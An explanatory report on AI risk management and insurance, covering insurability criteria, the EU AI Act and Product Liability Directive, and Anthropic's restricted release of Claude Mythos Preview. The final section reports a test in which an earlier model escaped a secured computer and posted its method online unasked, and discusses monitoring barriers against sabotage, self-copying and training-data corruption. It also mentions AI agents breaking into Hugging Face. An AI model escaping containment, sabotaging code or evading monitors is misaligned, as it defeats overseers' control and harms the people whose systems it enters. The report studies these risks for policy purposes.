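# Managing AI risk before release and insuring the risk that remains

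## Residual risk and the conditions for insuring it

A company that builds an AI system (a developer) or puts one to use (a deployer) has two broad ways of dealing with the harm the system may cause. It can reduce the harm by testing the system, redesigning it and studying how people will use it before release. It can also settle in advance who will pay for any harm that remains. Businesses often do this by buying insurance, in which an insurer promises to pay certain losses in return for a fixed sum, the premium. Insurance by itself only changes who pays, although an insurer can make its customers more careful by inspecting them or charging the careless ones more.

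Inherent risk is the risk a system poses before anyone has taken measures against it, and residual risk is what remains afterward. Residual risk is rarely zero, especially for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. People can ask such a system almost anything, so nobody can test every request beforehand.

### From inherent to residual risk

Before releasing an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds, for example, a retailer first lists the hazards. The assistant might promise a refund that the retailer does not owe, reveal another customer's address, or give dangerous advice about a product. The retailer then estimates how many times a year each hazard will happen and how much it will cost each time. Multiplying these two numbers for each hazard and adding up the results gives the expected annual loss.

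The retailer then tries to reduce that figure. Its engineers might confine the assistant to the text of the refund policy, have a second program check each answer, or send any refund above a certain sum to an employee. They test the changed system, preferably on questions they did not use while making the changes, and with testers who are trying to make it fail. Someone with the power to stop the release then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the retailer goes back to an earlier step. Developers keep updating the models underneath such products, so the estimates become outdated and the retailer has to repeat much of this process after release.

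*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, lists four responses to a risk: avoidance, mitigation, transfer and retention. The retailer avoids the refund risk if it never lets the assistant discuss refunds. It mitigates, or reduces, the risk with checks like those above. It transfers the risk by paying an insurer to carry it, or by getting a supplier to accept liability in a contract. It retains, or accepts, whatever risk it decides to cover from its own funds. Most companies will mix all four. Jia and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on insurance can discourage safeguards, and argue that safeguards make the residual risk easier to insure. The Association is an international think tank funded by insurers, who would gain from selling more cover, so its advice not to treat insurance as the default carries some weight.

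### What a premium pays for

Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, break a premium down into its parts, which come to roughly this:

*premium = expected losses + safety loading + expenses + return on capital*

The safety loading covers the risk that losses in a given year exceed the average by bad luck, and the risk that the insurer estimated the average wrongly. The second risk can be large with a new technology. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI systems, predicts that ambiguity about novel risks will raise premiums. Expenses include salaries, commissions and claims handling. The return on capital, which includes the insurer's profit, goes to the investors whose money backs the insurer's policies.

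Some invented figures show how this compares with prevention. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives 100,000 answers a year, and 1% of them cause a loss of $200 each. That is 1,000 errors and an expected loss of $200,000. Checks costing $50,000 a year would cut the error rate to 0.2% and the expected loss to $40,000. Suppose also that insurers pay out 60% of premiums as losses and need the other 40% for everything else. Full cover then costs the expected loss divided by 0.6.

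| The retailer's choice | Checks | Average losses it pays itself | Premium | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, no insurance | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| No checks, full insurance | $0 | $0 | $333,000 | $333,000 |
| Checks, no insurance | $50,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Checks and full insurance | $50,000 | $0 | $67,000 | $117,000 |

The checks are worth buying because $50,000 of spending removes $160,000 of losses. The insurance is a poor buy with or without the checks. It has to cost more on average than the losses it covers, and the retailer would be paying the difference for certainty it hardly needs. If errors are independent and average 200 a year, the yearly count will be within about 28 of that average in 19 years out of 20. The loss in those years will be between about $34,000 and $46,000, which the retailer can budget for.

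The retailer might also face a 1-in-500 chance each year of a single $50 million loss, for example if the assistant recommends using a product in a way that injures many people. The expected cost is only $100,000 a year, half that of the unchecked refund errors. But the retailer could not survive the loss, and saving for it at $100,000 a year would take 500 years. Insurance suits this kind of loss. At the same 60% ratio, the cover would cost about $167,000 a year, and a retailer with a few million dollars might well buy it while paying for the small errors itself.

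Because an insurer covers many customers, it can take on this risk when the retailer cannot. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re (a reinsurer sells insurance to insurers), calls it the insurance company's paradox that an insurer takes on other people's uncertainty for a living, yet usually becomes more stable as it takes on more. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) resolves the paradox with the law of large numbers. An insurer with 100 customers, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim, expects one claim a year, with a typical deviation of about one claim. With 10,000 customers, it expects 100 claims, with a typical deviation of about 10. The typical deviation has fallen from about 100% of the expected total to about 10%.

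Pooling helps much less with rare losses. If 500 retailers each carry the 1-in-500 risk, their insurer collects about $83 million a year in premiums and expects one $50 million claim. But in about one year out of four, it will receive two or more claims, which will exceed its premium income. The insurer must hold capital to cover those years, and investors want a return on that capital, so each retailer's premium would be higher than $167,000. The calculation also assumes that the 500 risks are independent, which they would not be if every assistant ran on the same faulty model.

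### Moral hazard and adverse selection

The table above assumes that the insurer knows whether the retailer has installed the checks. If the insurer doesn't know and charges $333,000 either way, a retailer that spends $50,000 on checks saves the insurer $160,000 but gets none of that saving, so it has no financial reason to install them. This is moral hazard: a party takes less care because someone else bears the loss. If the insurer can see the checks and lowers the premium to $67,000, the retailer saves $267,000 in premium by spending $50,000, which gives it a financial reason to install them.

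Adverse selection starts before the sale. An insurer that cannot tell a retailer with checks from one without might charge both $200,000, a premium based on their average expected loss of $120,000. The careful retailer, whose expected loss is $40,000, will not pay that much, so it leaves. The insurer is left with the careless retailer, whose cover should cost $333,000, and must raise the price or lose money. The riskiest buyers seek cover most, and each rise in price drives out more of the others. George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory in the 1970s. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, applies it to AI and predicts that cover shrinks or disappears when insurers cannot verify what buyers know.

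In February 2025 the Geneva Association polled 600 people with a say over their company's insurance, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Jia and colleagues report that more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Carrier Management (2025), a trade magazine, estimated from the report's charts that about half would pay 10% to 20% more and over 15% would pay more than 20% extra. The survey included only companies that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, and respondents did not have to commit to buying anything. More than 60% of the medium-sized and larger firms believed they already had such cover, although many ordinary business policies neither include nor exclude AI losses.

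Demand was highest among firms that used generative AI most and firms that had already suffered a severe failure. Jia and colleagues treat this as a hint of adverse selection. It is only a hint because heavy users have more to insure, and an insurer can ask about use and past failures and charge accordingly. An insurer will find it harder to learn how well a company looks after its system.

Insurers can leave the customer the first part of every loss (the retention) and cap what they will pay (the limit), so that the customer always has something at stake. They can also demand audits or certificates, or refuse to insure companies that lack certain safeguards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, cites the example of American car insurers, whose Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rates cars for crash safety. The risk of serious injury or death in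 a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and the proposal credits much of the fall to design changes that the ratings prompted.

Zeckhauser (1996), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, argues that when preventing a catastrophe depends mostly on the customer, even an insurer with unlimited money should leave the customer some of the risk of high losses. But a company without insurance may also have little reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A 1-in-500 annual chance of a $50 million loss amounts to an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A retailer worth $5 million bears only $10,000 of that, and the people it injures bear the rest. If it considered only its own money, it would spend no more than $10,000 a year on prevention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the related point that incentives for care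 are most distorted for catastrophic risks. An insurer that had promised to cover the full $50 million would have more reason than the retailer to insist on prevention, provided it could see what the retailer was doing.

### Risks with and without a known frequency

The retailer could arrive at the 1% error rate and the 1-in-500 chance of disaster in very different ways. It can measure the error rate by putting 10,000 typical questions to the assistant. If it counts about 100 costly mistakes, it has a usable estimate. Michael Berger, who ran AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re, described this approach to a conference of risk managers, according to Business Insurance's *AI risks measurable, often insurable* (2024). An analyst takes a data set of a tool's answers and works out how often the tool presents false information as true. Munich Re sells cover of this kind, so it has an interest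 in the method. An opinion piece, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, objects that the rate changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the version of the model and the business context. A measured 1% is the rate for one version on one set of questions, though it is still much better than having no number.

No such test exists for the disaster. At 100,000 answers a year, a 1-in-500 yearly chance means one disastrous answer in 50 million. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a failure is at least that rare takes about three times that many trials, or 150 million, without a failure. To collect them, the retailer would have to run the assistant for 1,500 years with the same model and the same sort of customers.

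The economist Frank Knight used the word risk only for cases where the probability is known and called the rest uncertainty. The reinsurer Gen Re explains the difference with two urns, an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 20 marbles, one of them amber, so anyone can work out a fair price for a bet on drawing amber. The other is frosted, and nobody knows how many of its 20 marbles are amber. Gen Re's August 2026 article, *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, describes an imaginary insurer that has sold 10,000 cyber policies. Each year about 2% of its customers have an ordinary incident costing $250,000 on average, so the insurer expects $50 million in annual losses and can price them from its own records. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker tampers with the assistant's model so that it recommends code with a hidden way in.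 No insurer has recorded such a loss, so this one can calculate only its maximum loss, which is $8 billion (4,000 policies with a limit of $2 million each). If the contracts cap this kind of loss at $100,000 per policy, the maximum drops to $400 million, whatever the probability. The cap protects the insurer but leaves its customers to bear up to $7.6 billion of the loss.

Unknown odds can sometimes become known. Berliner separates uncertainty that comes from ignorance from uncertainty that comes from indeterminacy, where the outcome is unpredictable in principle. Uncertainty about an untested assistant's error rate comes from ignorance, and a few weeks of testing would remove much of it.

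### Berliner's criteria and generative AI

Berliner's book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) set out nine criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI, grading each as a minimal challenge to insurability, some challenge, or a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. The table gives the requirements as Biener and colleagues explain them, with Jia and colleagues' 2025 assessment beside each.

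| Criterion | What it requires | Generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses are independent and predictable | Where nobody validates a system properly, insurers struggle to tell whether its failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | One event cannot endanger the insurer's solvency | **Violation.** Faulty or malicious code could cause massive disruption, and failures in health care or finance could be very costly |
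| Average loss | Moderate | **Violation.** Misinformation or a regulator's fine can make a single incident expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough events for insurers to learn from | Data are scarce and uses vary, but there should be enough losses in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | No excessive moral hazard or adverse selection | **Violation.** Insurers may be unable to verify the risks or how a business manages them |
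| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond the reach of smaller firms |
| Cover limits | Buyers find them acceptable | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover agrees with society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unwelcome to policymakers |
| Law | The law allows the cover | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing |

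All three violations are actuarial. (CSIS names the same three in its detailed discussion, but its opening list of key judgments includes loss frequency instead of average loss.) Jia and colleagues find that traditional AI, which sorts or predicts within a narrow task, does much better, fitting most of the criteria relatively well. They call their grading "inherently subjective", and hardly any claims data supports it.

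Information asymmetry is the best supported of the three. An outsider can often assess a company's cyber security from public data, as Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine notes in the Geneva Association's report, but a company's AI systems are mostly hidden from outsiders. A mid-2025 survey of 144 market participants by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, found that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting", as quoted by CSIS. Insurers therefore often don't know whether a customer uses AI, though they could find out fairly easily by asking.

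CSIS has a weaker case that losses have no stable average. It cites the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI company Anthropic. It attributes them all to one failure, a system confidently generating false content. But the Arup case was a fraud by people using AI as a tool, the Anthropic case concerned copyright, and the Google figure is what a plaintiff asked for. An insurer would cover these under separate policies, and losses within one kind of use might vary far less. The retailer's refund errors, at $200 each, pose no problem under the average-loss criterion. Generative AI has so many uses that a single grade for all of it is little help in judging any one product.

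Cyber risk is a useful comparison because Martin Eling, who helped to write the Geneva Association's report, had assessed it against the same nine criteria ten years earlier. That study, by Biener and colleagues, identified 994 cyber incidents in a database of 22,075 publicly reported operational losses from 1971 to 2009. The average loss was about $41 million and the median only $1.9 million. They found that the average and maximum losses were not obstacles to insurance, but that linked losses, missing data and information asymmetry were. The largest loss in their data was $13 billion, but they considered the maximum manageable partly because other operational losses had been much larger and partly because insurers limit what they cover. A policy with a $50 million limit would have covered 92% of the incidents in full.

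By that reasoning, an insurer can meet the criterion for almost any risk by setting a low enough limit. A retailer facing a possible $50 million loss might find an insurer willing to sell it $5 million of cover. The retailer would have to bear the other $45 million, and if its money ran out, the people it had injured would bear the rest.

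## The EU AI Act: reducing risk before a system is sold

The retailer with the refund assistant could decide how much to test and how much risk to accept. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, limits that freedom for "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices. A refund chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system (or has it developed) and sells it under its own name. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

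Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a risk management process. This requirement was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force six days earlier, postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment. Companies that build AI into products such as medical devices and machinery have until August 2, 2028. No company has had to comply yet, so nobody can measure Article 9's effect on accidents or insurance claims.

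### The steps in Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, describes a process that runs for as long as the system is in use. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when used as intended. It then estimates how serious these risks are, along with the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After release, it adds any further risks it finds in its monitoring data.

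The provider must then address the risks in a fixed order. It must first remove or reduce them through design as far as is "technically feasible". For risks it can't eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate, such as a human check. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, train them. Safety engineers use the same order for other products, because a design change protects people whether or not they read and follow a warning.

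Before selling the system, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. A company that chose the pass mark after seeing the results could always pass. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable. If either is not, the provider must reduce it further or keep the system off the market.

Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Other risks fall outside the article but remain after release. The article also excludes purely financial losses to the provider or its customers. An insurer would therefore need a different list of hazards that includes lawsuits and refunds.

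### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads and ranks job applications, and employers interview the applicants near the top. The hazards mostly concern fundamental rights, above all the right not to suffer discrimination. The table gives an invented but realistic version of the provider's list.

| Hazard | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The software learns from past hiring decisions that favored men | Design: train it on the results of skills tests instead | The skills tests may also favor men, though less |
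| It marks down people who took time off for illness or children | Design: remove career gaps from the data | It can still infer a gap from the dates of other entries |
| It misreads applications with an unusual layout | Control: send files that it reads with low confidence to a recruiter | It misreads some files with high confidence |
| Recruiters accept the ranking without thinking | Control and training: mix some low-ranked applicants into each shortlist and teach recruiters why | Busy recruiters skip them |
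| An employer uses it for a kind of job that the provider never tested | Design and information: restrict it to tested jobs and list them in the instructions | An employer picks the wrong job title to get around the restriction |

To test for the first hazard, the provider might set a limit beforehand of 5 percentage points on the gap between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. If about 30% of qualified applicants reach the shortlist, a test with 1,800 men and 1,800 women measures the gap to within about 3 points either way, at 95% confidence. To allow for this sampling error, the software passes if the measured gap is 2 points or less.

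Smaller groups are harder to protect. If the test compares 100 deaf applicants with 1,800 hearing ones, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the software would fail the 5-point threshold even if the test found no gap. The provider would need nearly 400 deaf applicants for a measured gap of zero to pass. If it can't find that many, it has to loosen the threshold, keep the software off the market, or sell it with a note that its treatment of deaf applicants is unknown.

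Software that passes can still do a lot of harm. If its true shortlisting rate is 2 percentage points lower for qualified women than for qualified men, and 100,000 qualified women apply through it each year, 2,000 fewer of them are shortlisted than if the rates were equal.

### What "acceptable" leaves open

Article 9 gives no figure for judging whether those 2,000 lost places are acceptable. It doesn't specify whether the provider may compare its software with human recruiters, who might produce a gap of 6 points, or whether the savings to employers count in the software's favor. It gives no method for combining a gender gap with a number of misread applications to get the overall residual risk. Its key sentence requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who makes that judgment.

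*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, makes the provider responsible for deciding whether the residual risks are acceptable in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider must set objective criteria for this decision, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The Act does not require an outside body to approve hiring software before sale, though national authorities can investigate it later.

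Leaving out a numerical limit makes sense because any single limit would be wrong for most systems. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable in software that sorts applications by language but unacceptable in a device that recommends insulin doses. However, the company that profits from the sale sets the threshold, so it has a reason to choose a loose one, which is cheaper to meet.

Standards could narrow that freedom. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has officially recognised, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The risk management standard is still a draft. Germany's public enquiry on it closed on November 11, 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI Act drafts to skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and they then address comments in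 the next version. Anyone who objects that the draft lacks risk levels may therefore have to wait until the second edition for a response.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on Article 9, but they are unlikely to explain how much risk is acceptable. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists them in its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) as guidelines on paragraph 10, which lets companies combine the Article 9 process with risk procedures under other EU laws. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance to keep the Act's safeguards effective as the technology changes.

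### Who pays for harm after release

The AI Act does not entitle an injured person to compensation. That depends on liability law, which the EU has also revised. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", and a correction in May 2026 made the start a day earlier.) Each country has to write the Directive into its own law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a review by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November, according to another law firm, Wolf Theiss, in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

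Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, which usually means less safe than the public has a right to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own brand on someone else's system. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the underlying model.

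The manufacturer cannot limit this liability by contract with the injured person, and national law cannot cap it, so the manufacturer can owe more than its insurance policy will pay. The Directive allows, but does not require, countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers.

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The European Parliament and Council explain in its preamble that financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If the ranking software unfairly keeps a woman off a shortlist, she therefore can't use the Directive to claim for the discrimination or the lost job, and would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection. ActuIA's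 *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French AI news site, describes the same limit for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

The Directive will matter more for products that can injure someone, such as software that recommends insulin doses. A patient who receives a dangerous recommendation might have no idea how the software works, so the Directive makes the case easier to prove:

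- Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. This could include its test results and its reasons for accepting the residual risk. If it fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's duties begin, a failure to carry out the testing in Article 9 could well count as such a breach.
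- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The patient does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions. But a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing everything that might go wrong. Information for deployers, the last of Article 9's measures, therefore gives the manufacturer the least protection in court.

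One defence bears directly on residual risk. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Its own engineers' knowledge is irrelevant, so a company that ran 10,000 tests and found nothing would still be liable if a published method could have exposed the fault. According to the preamble, the relevant period is the whole time the product was under the manufacturer's control, and software stays under its control for as long as it can send updates. The defence might therefore no longer cover a fault that researchers learn to detect a year after the sale.

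The preamble also holds manufacturers liable for harm when they design a product that can develop unexpected behavior. A developer will probably struggle to argue that a rare dangerous answer was undiscoverable, since AI systems are widely known to give such answers sometimes, even if nobody could have predicted that particular one. No court has ruled on this yet, and the answer may vary by country. Reed Smith reports that Finland excludes the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

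### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, might have helped people such as the rejected job applicant, who may have to prove that someone was at fault. It would have reduced what claimants had to prove and let courts demand evidence from the other side, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the plan, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It withdrew the proposal that October. A European Parliament committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

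The argument resumed in October 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the Parliament want a new liability act. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive would help little in such a case. It exempts a manufacturer that can prove it had not marketed the product or put it into service, and it doesn't compensate for damage to property used only for work.

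Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, has also repeatedly said the Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. Their argument does not really answer the case for liability. The Act may prevent some break-ins, and the EU can fine violators, but a fine does not compensate the company whose systems the agent entered.

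### Whether compliance lowers an insurer's losses

A provider that follows Article 9 conscientiously should cost its insurer less. It will have looked for hazards, changed the design before resorting to warnings, and tested against a pass mark fixed in advance. It will also have records an insurer can ask to see before setting a price, which would reduce the information asymmetry that Jia and colleagues count among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. It will also avoid the presumption of a defect that comes with breaking safety rules.

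A skeptic would reply that the process mainly documents effort. One provider could allow a gender gap of 2 points and another a gap of 10, and both could claim to comply. The draft standard expressly does not cover managing the risks that organizations themselves face, so a company could complete every step without estimating the cost of a single lawsuit. Under the Product Liability Directive, compliance excuses a manufacturer only if obeying the law made the product defective. The records might even help a claimant by showing that the provider knew about a hazard and accepted it.

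The skeptic is more convincing about hiring software, because the provider chooses its own measure of fairness and many of the people the software harms have no claim under the Directive. The optimist's argument is stronger for the insulin software, where a design change that prevents an injury also prevents a claim.

Even there, the insurer's losses can fall without any fall in injuries. Suppose the insulin software injures 10 people a year, 60% of them win compensation, and each winner gets €200,000. The insurer expects to pay €1.2 million a year. If better records help the manufacturer in court and only 30% win, the expected loss falls to €600,000, but the software still injures 10 people, and seven of them get nothing, up from four. If a better design halves the injuries and 60% still win, the expected loss is also €600,000, but only five people are injured and two of them get nothing.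 An insurer that looked only at its payouts would offer the same discount in both cases.

Telling them apart requires counting injuries as well as claims. The Commission's first evaluation of the Directive, due by December 9, 2030, must cover the availability of product liability insurance, but the Directive does not require it to include such a count.

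## Claude Mythos Preview: deciding whether and how to release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A provider of hiring software can count the applicants its product treats unfairly, but the developer of a frontier model also has to judge the risk of harms that have never happened, such as criminals using the model to break into thousands of companies in a week. The leading developers have written their own safety policies for deciding whether and how to release these models, and lawmakers have begun to build on those policies.

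On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. It offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it for cybersecurity, mainly to find and fix flaws in their systems before criminals could exploit them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use in its announcement of the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of the evidence about the decision comes from Anthropic, which stood to gain from a reputation for both powerful models and caution.

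### The threats in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, in February 2026. Under earlier versions, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a fixed package of safeguards. The current version keeps thresholds but puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports. When it releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to explain how the model changes the assessment in the last report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview does this for four threats.

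| Threat | When it applies | Anthropic's conclusion in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Hard to be sure whether it does; with safeguards, the risk is very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | It does not; the risk is low, with substantial uncertainty |
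| Automated research | The model compresses two years of progress into one | It does not, but Anthropic is less confident of this than for any earlier model |
| Misalignment (the model acts against its developer's intentions) | Staff rely on the model heavily and give it access to sensitive systems | It applies; the risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models |

Hacking by the model's users is not one of the four, although it was the main reason for the restriction. Anthropic states in a footnote that the policy did not require it to hold the model back, so another developer with the same policy and test results could have put Mythos Preview on general sale without breaking it.

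### What the tests found

Anthropic had the model search for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. It found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

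A flaw becomes much more dangerous once someone has an exploit, working code that uses the flaw to take control of a program. In one test, Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 70.8% of the 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model Anthropic was selling to everyone by June, did so in 8.8%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next Mythos model.

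The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so 70.8% is not the chance of breaking into a real user's computer. Anthropic also found that nearly every success in its original run relied on the same two bugs, which now have patches. Because of this overlap, the 250 attempts are far less useful for estimating a probability than 250 independent trials would be.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed an entire attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. But no model completed an attack on a similar network with basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine, and neither network had defenders actively responding. In April, outside testers had reported that an early version failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment. By June, the Institute had seen Mythos Preview complete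 a simulated attack of that kind in 3 of 10 attempts, so failing a test once is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The conclusions on weapons and automated research depended more on human judgment. In one trial, biology PhDs used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and all of their plans had critical shortcomings. Experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. For automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on its experience using the model, because Mythos Preview already did very well on the formal tests.

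METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's previous assessment of the risks from automated research, which covered an earlier model. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the assessment did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

### Safeguards and restricted access

Before letting its staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. It had never done this for a model before. Staff began using the early version on February 24, and Anthropic then limited outside access because of the hacking results.

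Anthropic guards against biological weapons with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. It chose not to block hacking requests from the Glasswing partners, because security teams need to ask for many of the same things as criminals. Instead, it monitors those requests with probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The probes sort requests into three groups: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those that are sometimes innocent, such as writing an exploit; and those that are usually innocent, such as finding a vulnerability. Monitoring without blocking detects misuse only after it has begun, so protection against hacking depends mostly on choosing trustworthy partners.

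### How Anthropic judged the remaining risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the threat from the model itself. It considers whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful, and then whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It examines six possibilities, such as the model hiding weaknesses in Anthropic's code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic grades its reasons for reassurance about each one. No grade in the report's summary is above moderate, but the report concludes that the overall risk is "very low".

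Several moderate barriers can together provide strong protection if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 1-in-10 chance of attempting sabotage, monitoring misses 1 attempt in 10, and human reviewers miss 1 in 10 of the attempts that get past monitoring. The chance of successful sabotage is then 1 in 1,000. But if a model that fools the monitoring would always fool the reviewers too, the chance is 1 in 100. Anthropic doesn't give such numbers for its barriers, so readers can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

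The evidence on whether the model would attempt harm is mixed. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but says it probably also poses the greatest alignment risk, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less. In one test, a simulated user asked an earlier version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

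The one frequency Anthropic publishes comes from its automated monitoring, which found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses. That is fewer than 200 cases per 100 million responses. An insurer would also need to know how much these cases cost, and most probably cost nothing.

The update measures severity only in relative terms. It prioritizes events that could greatly raise the likelihood of major harm from future AI, for example by raising the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more. A rise from 2% to 3% would qualify, as would a rise from 2 in a million to 3 in a million. Without a starting probability, nobody can calculate an expected loss from this threshold.

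### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, went on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the change to improved classifiers. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepts that they will catch some harmless requests. It also keeps records of all use for 30 days to help find new kinds of attack.

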